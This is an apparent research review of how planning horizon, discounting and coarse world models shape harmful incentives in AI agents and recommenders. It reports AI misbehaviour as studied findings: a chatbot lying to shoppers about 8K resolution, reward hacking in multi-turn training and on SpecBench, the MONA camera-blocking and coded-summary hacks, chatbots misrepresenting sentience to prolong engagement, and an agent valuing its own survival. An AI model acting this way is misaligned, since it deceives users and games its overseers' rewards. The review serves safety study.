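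A long enough horizon provably makes it optimal for an AI system to influence a person in a fairly broad class of environments. The environment must have finitely many states and no randomness, and the person must have only two possible cognitive states. The system must also be able to reach a point where one action irreversibly moves the person from the first cognitive state to the second. Under these conditions, if some policy earns a higher long-run average reward than any policy that leaves the person alone, every optimal policy influences the person once the horizon is long enough.

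This is because the set-up loses a fixed amount of reward, while the total advantage grows with every step. If the set-up loses 1,000 and the person then yields 2 more per step, influence comes out ahead after 500 steps. The theorem assumes no discounting. With discounting, the advantage is worth at most 2/(1−γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99, so the system would never recover the 1,000. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he returns to his original views when the system does nothing.

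### Clickbait and the last step

Clickbait has the opposite pattern. It increases engagement now but leaves users disillusioned with later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues therefore find it optimal at a horizon of one step, but not for a system that always plans more than one step ahead.

Suppose a recommender system gets a reward of 2 for showing ordinary news and 3 for showing clickbait, but the recommendation after clickbait earns 0 while the user's trust recovers. A system that maximizes only the immediate reward shows clickbait whenever the user trusts it and averages 1.5 per step. Showing only news would average 2.

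However, a longer horizon removes the clickbait completely only if the horizon moves forward with the system. In a fixed episode of ten steps, the system's best plan is to show news nine times and then clickbait once, for a total of 21 instead of 20, because the loss of trust comes after the episode ends. A system that looks just two steps ahead but replans at every step always shows news, because the next step always counts. Carroll and colleagues call these two meanings of "horizon" episode length and planning depth.

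With these numbers, clickbait increases the agent's discounted return only if γ is below 0.5, and converting Bob increases it only if γ is above 0.5, so a designer cannot rule out both by choosing a discount factor. If clickbait did more damage, so that the next recommendation had a reward of −2, it would increase the return only if γ were below 0.25, and any γ between 0.25 and 0.5 would prevent both harms. Whether a safe range exists therefore depends on the particular harms.

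The same kind of influence can also become attractive and then unattractive again as the horizon grows. In another example from the same paper, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the rewards turn negative.

| Horizon in steps | Total from influence | Total from inaction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | 1 | Inaction |
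| 5 | 4 | 5 | Inaction |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | Influence |
| 15 | 19 | 15 | Influence |
| 16 | 15 | 16 | Inaction |
| 20 | −11 | 20 | Inaction |

A designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would see no influence at either and might wrongly conclude that 10 was safe. Carroll and colleagues construct an environment where the best choice alternates with every step added to the horizon, though they expect such cases to be rare in practice.

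### YouTube's longer horizons

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that its test succeeded. They cite a 2019 talk by M. Chen on reinforcement learning at the company but give no measurements. They also warn that a longer horizon could let a recommender discover how to make users addicted, which takes longer than attracting a click. Whether real recommenders learn to do this is still an open question.

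It can also be hard to tell what horizon a recommender has. In 2016, YouTube chose each video for its effect on the user's watch time over the whole session. That watch time depended on videos the system would choose later, even though the system looks short-sighted because it optimised one recommendation at a time. If engineers repeatedly retrain such a system on the behaviour of its latest version, each round improves on the last. Carroll and colleagues argue that under a simple version of this set-up, the system would eventually behave like a planner with a long horizon.

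### Why a short horizon can encourage gambling

A short horizon can also hide what an agent loses when it can no longer continue. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It cannot lose more than it has, so on a budget of 10 it counts a loss of 100 as a loss of 10.

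Their main example is a chat assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. It chooses among three kinds of reply:

| Reply | Possible rewards | True average | Average as counted on a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better on average. With many rounds left, it asks for more detail and builds up satisfaction slowly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared the optimal policies and found that the agent stopped choosing the risky action somewhere between horizons of 100 and 200 steps.

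The change happens because a future round is valuable only if the agent survives to play it, so each extra round adds more value to a safe action than to a risky one. A rough calculation gives a similar range. A successful detailed answer raises the budget from 10 to 20 in one round, while asking for detail takes ten rounds. The nine rounds saved are worth at most about 63, at 7 per round. A 5 per cent chance of ending the conversation lowers the expected value by about 0.35 for every round that remains. That is a loss of 35 with 100 rounds left and 70 with 200, so the gamble is worthwhile in the shorter conversation but not in the longer one.

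A longer horizon makes this agent cautious without making it count the user's full loss. It still counts the −100 as −10 and avoids the detailed answer only to keep the conversation going. If the rest of the loss falls on the user, raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 does not change the agent's choice. Designers can sometimes raise the reward for the safe result instead, if the risky action cannot also produce that result. The agent is cautious because it values its own survival, the same motive that worries people who expect long-range planners to resist shutdown.

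These results assume a perfect planner that knows every probability. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave language models a similar choice. A player starts with $1 and repeatedly chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. With three rounds, the best plan that starts with gold averages a final total of $6.88, against $6.50 for the best plan that starts with silver. With ten rounds, choosing silver every time guarantees $11, while gold followed by nine silvers averages $10.

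Three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the gold coin first in the three-round game and the silver coin first in the ten-round game. When the researchers told them to answer quickly, they chose silver in the short game too, as two models without extended reasoning had done. More thinking therefore made the models take more risk when few rounds remained. The researchers present this as a qualitative illustration. Gemini 2.5 Pro also made an arithmetic mistake in the ten-round game that led it to undervalue the gold coin, so its switch to silver is weak evidence that it understood the effect of the horizon.

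### Sorting harms by the horizon they need

These examples suggest sorting harms by what a change of horizon can do about them:

| Kind of harm | Example | Shorter horizon | Longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a long set-up | Converting Bob | Can remove the incentive | Can create the incentive |
| Has a delayed cost that the reward eventually registers | Clickbait, or gambling with a small budget | Hides the cost | Reveals the cost |
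| Has a delayed cost that the reward never registers | Groundwater contamination when the reward counts only the plant's output | Does not reveal the cost | Does not reveal the cost |

The camera-blocking hack that MONA prevented also belongs in the first row. In the last row, the horizon can still affect whether the agent chooses the project for other reasons. For example, a plant agent with a short horizon might reject a polluting process because its profits arrive too late. Some harms belong in two rows. Addiction, for example, takes time to create, and a reward based on clicks may never reflect the harm to the user.

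### Evidence from language models

Developers rarely use discounting to set a language model's horizon. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1, and many set-ups give a single reward at the end. In such set-ups, developers control the horizon mainly through the length of the episode and the timing of feedback.

Lowering the discount factor γ makes agents finish sooner. In *GEM* (2025), a small language model had to guess a number between 1 and 50, and lower values of γ moved it towards binary search, which needs about 5.6 turns. In *ProCredit* (2026), discounting also reduced the number of turns, but accuracy fell, mainly on medium and hard tasks. An extra turn that leaves the task unchanged reduces the discounted value of everything that follows by a fraction 1−γ, or 5 per cent at γ = 0.95. This penalty is the same whatever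 the turn is for, so it would discourage an agent from checking for side effects as much as from wasting time.

In *RLHS*, the clearest experiment on delayed harm, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. One version learned from ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings they gave after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether the television they had bought met their requirements. In one example, the first chatbot falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the second truthfully said that none did.

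Liang and colleagues then tested both versions with 200 people. Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. After people learned whether their purchases met the requirements, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the first chatbot and was 3.71 for the second. The regret rate was 64 per cent with the first and 23 per cent with the second.

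This seems to conflict with MONA, because Farquhar and colleagues found that approval based on measured outcomes brought back a hack. Much of the difference comes from when the harmful behavior was rewarded. The shopping chatbot's lie earned a good rating immediately and harmed the customer later, so later feedback exposed it. The coded loan summaries earned their reward only through a later decision, so feedback that included the decision rewarded the code. Liang and colleagues also drew the outcomes from a model that could predict them independently of what the chatbot had said, so the chatbot had no incentive to distort the predictions.

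Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar argument about personal advice. They want AI companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being, because training on approval of the next reply rewards flattery. But they acknowledge that outcomes such as regret or progress towards a goal are hard to observe at scale and to trace to particular replies. Developers therefore tend to train on more plentiful signals, such as engagement.

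Measuring engagement over a longer period could make harmful incentives worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long on average. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, conversations lasted over 50 per cent longer. These are correlations, but a chatbot trained to maximise the length of the relationship might learn to produce such messages.

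Two experiments with multi-turn conversations show that the reward matters as well as the span. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), optimising each reply separately could harm a five-turn conversation with a simulated user, because individually acceptable replies had a bad combined effect. A policy that learned from feedback on the whole conversation did better. But in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), training over several turns did not prevent reward hacking. The reward model's scores kept rising while results on a separate evaluation fell, and the agent used some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. The reward model's scores did not reflect the flaw in either single-turn or multi-turn training, so a longer span could not correct it.

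Other experiments vary the length of a run and mainly measure capability. In *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), web agents trained with a limit of 5 steps learned quickly but then got worse, while those with 20 steps learned slowly and ended up more robust. In *Infrathon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run than with several short ones on all six tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking, and its worst-case gap rose from 21 percentage points on coding tasks under 10,000 lines to 100 on tasks over 25,000. However, it varied the size of the task while the agents' training horizon stayed the same. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* varied the horizon directly, but only between 1 and 4 steps in a grid world.

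### What a coarse long view would do

None of these experiments compares coarse and detailed planners, so we can only infer how representing the distant future coarsely would affect these harms.

A planner that seems to have a short horizon could still plan a long set-up if its steps are large. If "win the user's trust" is one skill that takes 50 small steps, a planner that looks three large steps ahead can include that skill in its plan. A designer who relies on truncation would therefore need to measure the horizon in small steps.

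Merging states could have the opposite effect. A planner whose model does not distinguish Bob the sceptic from Bob the believer cannot plan to convert him. It predicts the same reward for showing him a conspiracy theory in either state, roughly the average over the users in its data. If most of those users were sceptics, the average is negative and the planner does not show Bob conspiracy theories. If more than half were believers, it shows him conspiracy theories immediately, whatever its horizon, and may convert him by accident.

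When a harm eventually lowers the reward, a coarse model could predict it with very little detail. In the clickbait example, the planner gains 1 now and loses 2 later, so it will avoid clickbait if its forecast includes more than half of the loss. A single variable for the user's trust might be enough to predict that much.

Averages over large steps are less reliable when an agent can run out of budget during the step. Suppose the chat assistant starts with a budget of 10 and gives ten very detailed answers. A planner that treats these as one large step and adds up the true averages would predict a final budget of 55. But any bad reaction during those ten rounds would end the conversation, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A coarse model would need to predict the chance of stopping early as well as the average result.

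If the reward does not depend on the cost, adding the missing detail to the forecast would not change the agent's choice. The plant agent, for example, is rewarded only for output.

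## Whether the missing detail arrives in time

A plant agent whose reward does count the contamination will avoid the damage if it forecasts the damage early enough. Defenders of coarse planning can argue that such an agent loses little by starting with a rough picture, because it replans as it moves and fills in the details of whatever has come near. This argument holds only if the agent can still change course when the details appear.

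### How a planner refines its model as it moves

The planner that Baum and colleagues tested in grid worlds works this way. It divides the environment's states into groups, and in each group it either tracks a given fact exactly or ignores it. At the start, it tracks the facts that the reward depends on in every group, and other facts only where the environment's rules make them matter. In a grid with three closed doors, the reward depends on the agent's position and on whether it has damaged itself by hitting a wall or a door. The planner therefore tracks position and damage everywhere, but tracks each door only when the agent is in a square beside it, which reduces 1,600 states to 212 groups.

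The planner then alternates between planning and adjusting the groups. If a door's status affects the best action in one square, the planner starts tracking that door in the neighbouring squares too, and continues outwards until the status stops mattering. It also adds facts to groups with a high proximity score, which the agent is likely to reach soon, and merges groups with a low score where it can. Meanwhile the agent acts on the latest plan, so squares ahead of it gain detail and squares behind it lose detail.

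The results partly support the defence. In a three-key version of the grid, the planner found a successful plan in 7 of 10 runs when it had to finish planning before the agent moved. When it kept planning during the journey, the agent reached its goal in more than 90 per cent of runs. The planner ran for different lengths of time in the two set-ups, so replanning may not account for the whole difference.

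Refinement also takes computing time, which can delay the detail. In a problem with 25 rooms and 839 million states, the agent reached its goal in almost half the runs, including one that used only about 2,000 groups of states. Runs in which the number of groups grew large always failed, because the planner slowed from more than two new plans per step to fewer than one every ten steps.

The starting model matters too. In a set of factory problems, the planner had to begin with every state in a single group, and the agent never earned any reward. In a driving problem, the planner succeeded in 40 per cent of runs after the researchers chose a better starting model by hand. A very coarse model may contain too little information to show where more detail is needed.

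Differences in detail can also distort a plan. In the door problem, each attempt to open a door succeeds 10 per cent of the time. A planner that omits the door when the agent is far away assumes a 50 per cent chance that it is already open. An early version of the planner therefore had the agent walk away and come back, on the assumption that the door might then be open, instead of continuing to try the handle. It valued this plan at −19.0, better than the −27.5 of the best possible plan, but the agent never reached its goal.

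Baum and colleagues call this the ostrich effect. They corrected it by making the planner ignore the same facts in all the outcomes it compares at each step. Without such a correction, a plant agent could prefer a process with unknown effects on groundwater to one with a small known effect, because the unknown process gets an average forecast.

### The cost of finishing a large step

Even an agent that receives new information in time may not use it until it has finished its current large step. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) distinguishes two losses from planning in large steps. Execution loss comes from finishing each large step instead of reconsidering along the way. Policy loss comes from the agent having learned to choose large steps on the assumption that it would finish them.

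Their example is a grid with an obstacle in the middle and a corridor on each side. The agent starts at the bottom, near the right-hand corridor, and its goal is in the top left corner. Every move has a reward of −1. The agent chooses subgoals five squares away and moves towards them one square at a time. At the bottom of each corridor, it has a 50 per cent chance of being carried two squares up the left corridor or the whole length of the right one, depending on which it is in.

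An agent that always finishes its large steps does best on the left, where it needs 12 moves. If chance carries it two squares up the corridor, it overshoots its subgoal and goes back one square to reach it, so it gains nothing. If the agent reconsiders after every move, it continues upwards and needs 10 moves when it is lucky, or 11 on average.

An agent that has learned to reconsider goes right instead. One move takes it to the bottom of the right-hand corridor, where half the time it is carried straight to the top. If not, it steps up and back down to try again, which takes two moves per attempt. It needs two extra moves on average, then five to reach the goal, for an average total of 8. If this agent had to finish every large step, it would take 14 moves, because after a lucky jump to the top it would walk four squares back down to its subgoal.

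| What the agent learned to do | Return if it finishes each large step | Return if it reconsiders at every move |
|---|---|---|
| Finish each large step | −12 | −11 |
| Reconsider at every move | −14 | −8 |

The execution loss is 1, the difference between −12 and −11. The policy loss is 3, the difference between −11 and −8. Letting an existing agent interrupt itself therefore recovers only a quarter of the total loss in this example, and recovering the rest requires retraining.

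Liu and Jing prove that reconsidering at every step is at least as good as any other schedule under two conditions. First, the agent's choice of large steps must already be optimal for the schedule it was trained on, with all its lower-level skills held fixed. Second, the hierarchy must have only two levels, or every choice open to a lower-level task must also be open to the higher-level one. With two levels, continuing the current large step is always one of the options, so an agent with accurate values loses nothing by comparing it with the others. In deeper hierarchies, intermediate tasks can have rewards of their own, and returning control to the top too often can make the overall result worse.

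They also tested the idea in a four-room maze where chance replaced some of the agent's intended moves. The table gives the average number of moves to the goal when a third were replaced.

| Random event | Skills | Finishes large steps | Reconsiders | Reconsiders and learned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip to a neighbouring square | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip to a neighbouring square | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
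| Jump to any square | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Jump to any square | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Reconsidering helped more in less predictable environments. It raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate from 49 to 72 per cent in a task with random disturbances, but only from 92 to 94 per cent in the standard version. Agents that reconsidered at every step from the start of training did poorly, because constant interruption kept them from learning the skills. Liu and Jing therefore let agents finish their large steps while they collect experience, and interrupt them only once they are in use.

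These agents always tracked which square they were in. A planner that merged the squares of a corridor would not detect that it had moved forward by chance, so it could reconsider at every move and still make the same choice. An agent therefore needs both frequent reconsideration and finer detail to react to a harm that becomes visible halfway through a large step.

### When the warning comes too late

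Refinement prevents a harm only if the harm becomes visible while the agent can still avert it. This condition can be written with three quantities. The warning is the number of steps before the harm at which the detail appears. The lag is the number of steps between the last chance to prevent the harm and the harm itself. The response time is how long the agent takes to change its plan. The agent can avert the harm if

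warning ≥ lag + response time

Suppose the plant agent's model shows groundwater in detail 50 steps ahead, so damage at step 500 becomes visible at step 450. If the damage results from a choice at step 480, the lag is 20 steps, and the agent has 30 steps to change its plan. If it results from a choice at step 0, the lag is 500 steps, and the warning comes 450 steps too late.

Large steps can turn the first case into a failure. If the agent begins a 50-step procedure at step 440 and always finishes the procedures it starts, it will not choose again until step 490. The warning arrives in time at step 450, but the agent is still following the procedure at step 480. This is an execution loss, and letting the agent interrupt the procedure would prevent it.

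Waiting does not help with the long lag. If the agent puts off process B until step 300, the damage moves to step 800 and is still 500 steps away when the agent has to choose. Ordinary refinement relies on distant events coming closer as the agent moves, as a junction does for a driver, but this damage starts to come closer only after the agent has caused it.

The lag starts at the last chance to prevent the harm, which can come much later than the first cause. If the contaminant stays in a tank until step 470 and the agent can empty the tank before then, a warning at step 450 is early enough, even though process B began at step 0. The hard cases for coarse planning are therefore harms that become irreversible long before they occur.

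Baum and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when keys were far from their doors. A planner that compared only neighbouring squares had no basis for picking up the key when it reached it, and so could not unlock the door later. This was harmless because the agent could walk back for the key. The plant agent likewise has no basis for avoiding process B at step 0, but by step 450 it has no means of preventing the damage.

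Their proximity score gives somewhat earlier warning of permanent outcomes. A state that the agent will certainly pass through once, t steps from now, scores 0.05 × 0.95^t. A state that it will enter at step t and never leave scores 0.95^t, because every later step adds to the total. If the planner refines any state that scores above 0.0038, detail appears at these distances:

| Kind of state | Certain to happen | 10 per cent chance |
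|---|---|---|
| The agent passes through once | 50 steps ahead | 5 steps ahead |
| The agent never leaves | 108 steps ahead | 63 steps ahead |

The planner therefore gets more warning of an unlikely but permanent outcome than of a certain but temporary one. Baum and colleagues consider this useful, because planners usually need to avoid states they cannot leave. Even so, 108 steps is much less than 500. Raising the score's own discount from 0.95 to 0.99 would bring an outcome that is certain, permanent and 500 steps away above the threshold, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.0066. But it would also divert computation from the near future to the distant future.

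A less demanding remedy is to exempt a few facts from coarsening. Baum and colleagues' planner tracks damage to the agent everywhere because the reward depends on it, and the damage is permanent. A plant designer could similarly keep a crude "clean or contaminated" variable for groundwater at every distance. The model would also have to keep the link between process B and contamination, or the variable would be of little use for the choice at step 0. The designer would need to know in advance which harms are slow and irreversible, and methods that penalise irreversible change have the same difficulty.

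### Plans that aim at impossible states

A distant plan can also depend on a state that the agent cannot reach. Many planners use a learned model to propose target states, then work out how to get to them. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls impossible targets a common failure and a safety risk, because most of these planners trust whatever their model proposes. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, tested a remedy. (They are not the group that built Dual-WM.)

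One of their test environments is a grid with lava, a sword, a shield and a monster. The agent needs both the sword and the shield to defeat the monster, and it can never drop either. Some impossible targets are states that cannot exist, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others are states that can exist but that the agent can no longer reach. For example, an agent that holds both items may plan a route through a state in which it holds neither.

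A planner that treats unreachable targets as reachable will underestimate irreversible harm. After contamination, for example, "clean groundwater" may be a state that the model can represent but the agent can never reach again. The planner would then evaluate process B as if the groundwater could be cleaned up later.

In one planner, Skipper, about 3 per cent of the proposed targets could not exist and about 5 per cent were out of reach. The risk of failure grows with the number of subgoals in a plan. If each of ten subgoals independently had an 8 per cent chance of being impossible, the chance that at least one was impossible would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. LEAP, another planner in the tests, plans whole chains of subgoals, and one impossible subgoal can invalidate the chain.

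The remedy is an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a target. If the next state is the target, the estimate is 1. If the episode ends without success, the estimate is infinite. Otherwise, it is 1 plus the estimate from the next state. For an impossible target, the estimate rises with each update until the planner rejects the target.

The evaluator must learn from impossible targets as well as possible ones. The usual training method uses only states that the agent reached in the same episode, so the evaluator is never trained on a target that cannot exist. Zhao and colleagues took half of their training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the planner's proposals.

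The agents trained on 50 layouts of the grid and were tested on 80 new ones, with 20 independent runs. The evaluator made Skipper choose impossible targets less often and succeed more often on the new layouts. LEAP improved in the same two ways in a second environment. The evaluator also helped Dyna, an agent that learns from simulated single steps, by rejecting those that could not happen.

The check is limited for distant planning because the evaluator in these tests sorted distances into 16 bins, and the last bin covered everything from 16 steps upwards. The evaluator therefore could not distinguish a target 40 steps away from an impossible one. More bins would extend its range, but the agent would also need experience of longer journeys for targets to be sorted into them correctly.

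A coarse target can also pass a reachability check when only a harmful version of it is reachable. Zhao and colleagues prove that a target that stands for a set of states is reachable exactly when at least one of those states is. Suppose the plant agent's target is "high output", which covers both states with clean groundwater and states with contaminated groundwater. The evaluator will judge this target reachable even if the agent can reach only the contaminated states, and its result won't show that the clean ones are unreachable.

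The agent also needs something safe to do after it rejects a target. Zhao and colleagues suggest proposing another target or exploring more at random. Random exploration is acceptable in a simulated grid, but in a real plant it could cause the damage that the check was meant to prevent.

### What language-model agents notice on long tasks

Language-model agents usually have no explicit list of merged states or proximity scores, so researchers have to infer the agents' foresight from their choices. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 points at which an agent working on a software or machine-learning task could have taken either of two directions. They hid the later work that had shown which direction was better and asked 14 models to choose. Each model saw the options in both orders and had to pick the better direction both times to score, so random guessing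 would score 25 per cent.

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 per cent. Models did much worse when the deciding evidence appeared later, averaging 62.3 per cent when a decisive fact was already visible but 21.0 per cent when the evidence required a completed check or substantial further work. More reasoning did not help. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed two models' scores by −0.2 and +2.2 percentage points, even though they reasoned longest about the questions with the latest evidence.

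This fits the visibility condition, but part of the effect comes from how the researchers sorted the questions. They placed a question in the last category because the earlier record did not settle it, so it would have been harder even for an ideal planner. But a model can learn some of the missing foresight. Pan and colleagues trained a model on the reasoning of a teacher that had access to the outcomes, and the trained model made better choices on unseen tasks and completed more software tasks.

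Running a business gives an agent more chances to learn from delayed results. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models manage a simulated start-up for a year, with a growing payroll and some clients who acted against the company's interests. Each model played three times, starting with $200,000. Only three models consistently finished with more than that, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged a final balance of $1.27 million. The final balance depends on many skills, so we can't tell from it how many losses came from failing to foresee delayed costs. Developers have released stronger models since this April 2026 test.

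Agents can also fail to act on evidence that arrives in time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred in the first 18 per cent of the run, and the median gap between an error and its visible result was 67 per cent of the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88 per cent of those runs (about 60), no agent acted on the contradiction.

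In an example from another collection, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account Alex Turner, sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. The agent never checked the screen, which had shown what it had done.

In 31 per cent of the 95 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but no response removed the error. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed it in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again.

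Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures do not show how often agents in general ignore warnings. A language model, Claude, also did the labelling. Still, the results weaken the assumption that an agent will correct its plan once the missing detail appears. A warning at step 450 would be useless if the plant agent read the groundwater sensor and carried on.

These experiments do not measure how the detail in an agent's plan changes as the plan extends further into the future. Pan and colleagues tested single choices between two given directions, and Wang and colleagues traced errors after they occurred. An agent would have to notice a slow harm while its plan still seems to be going well, and neither study shows how often agents revise their plans in that situation.
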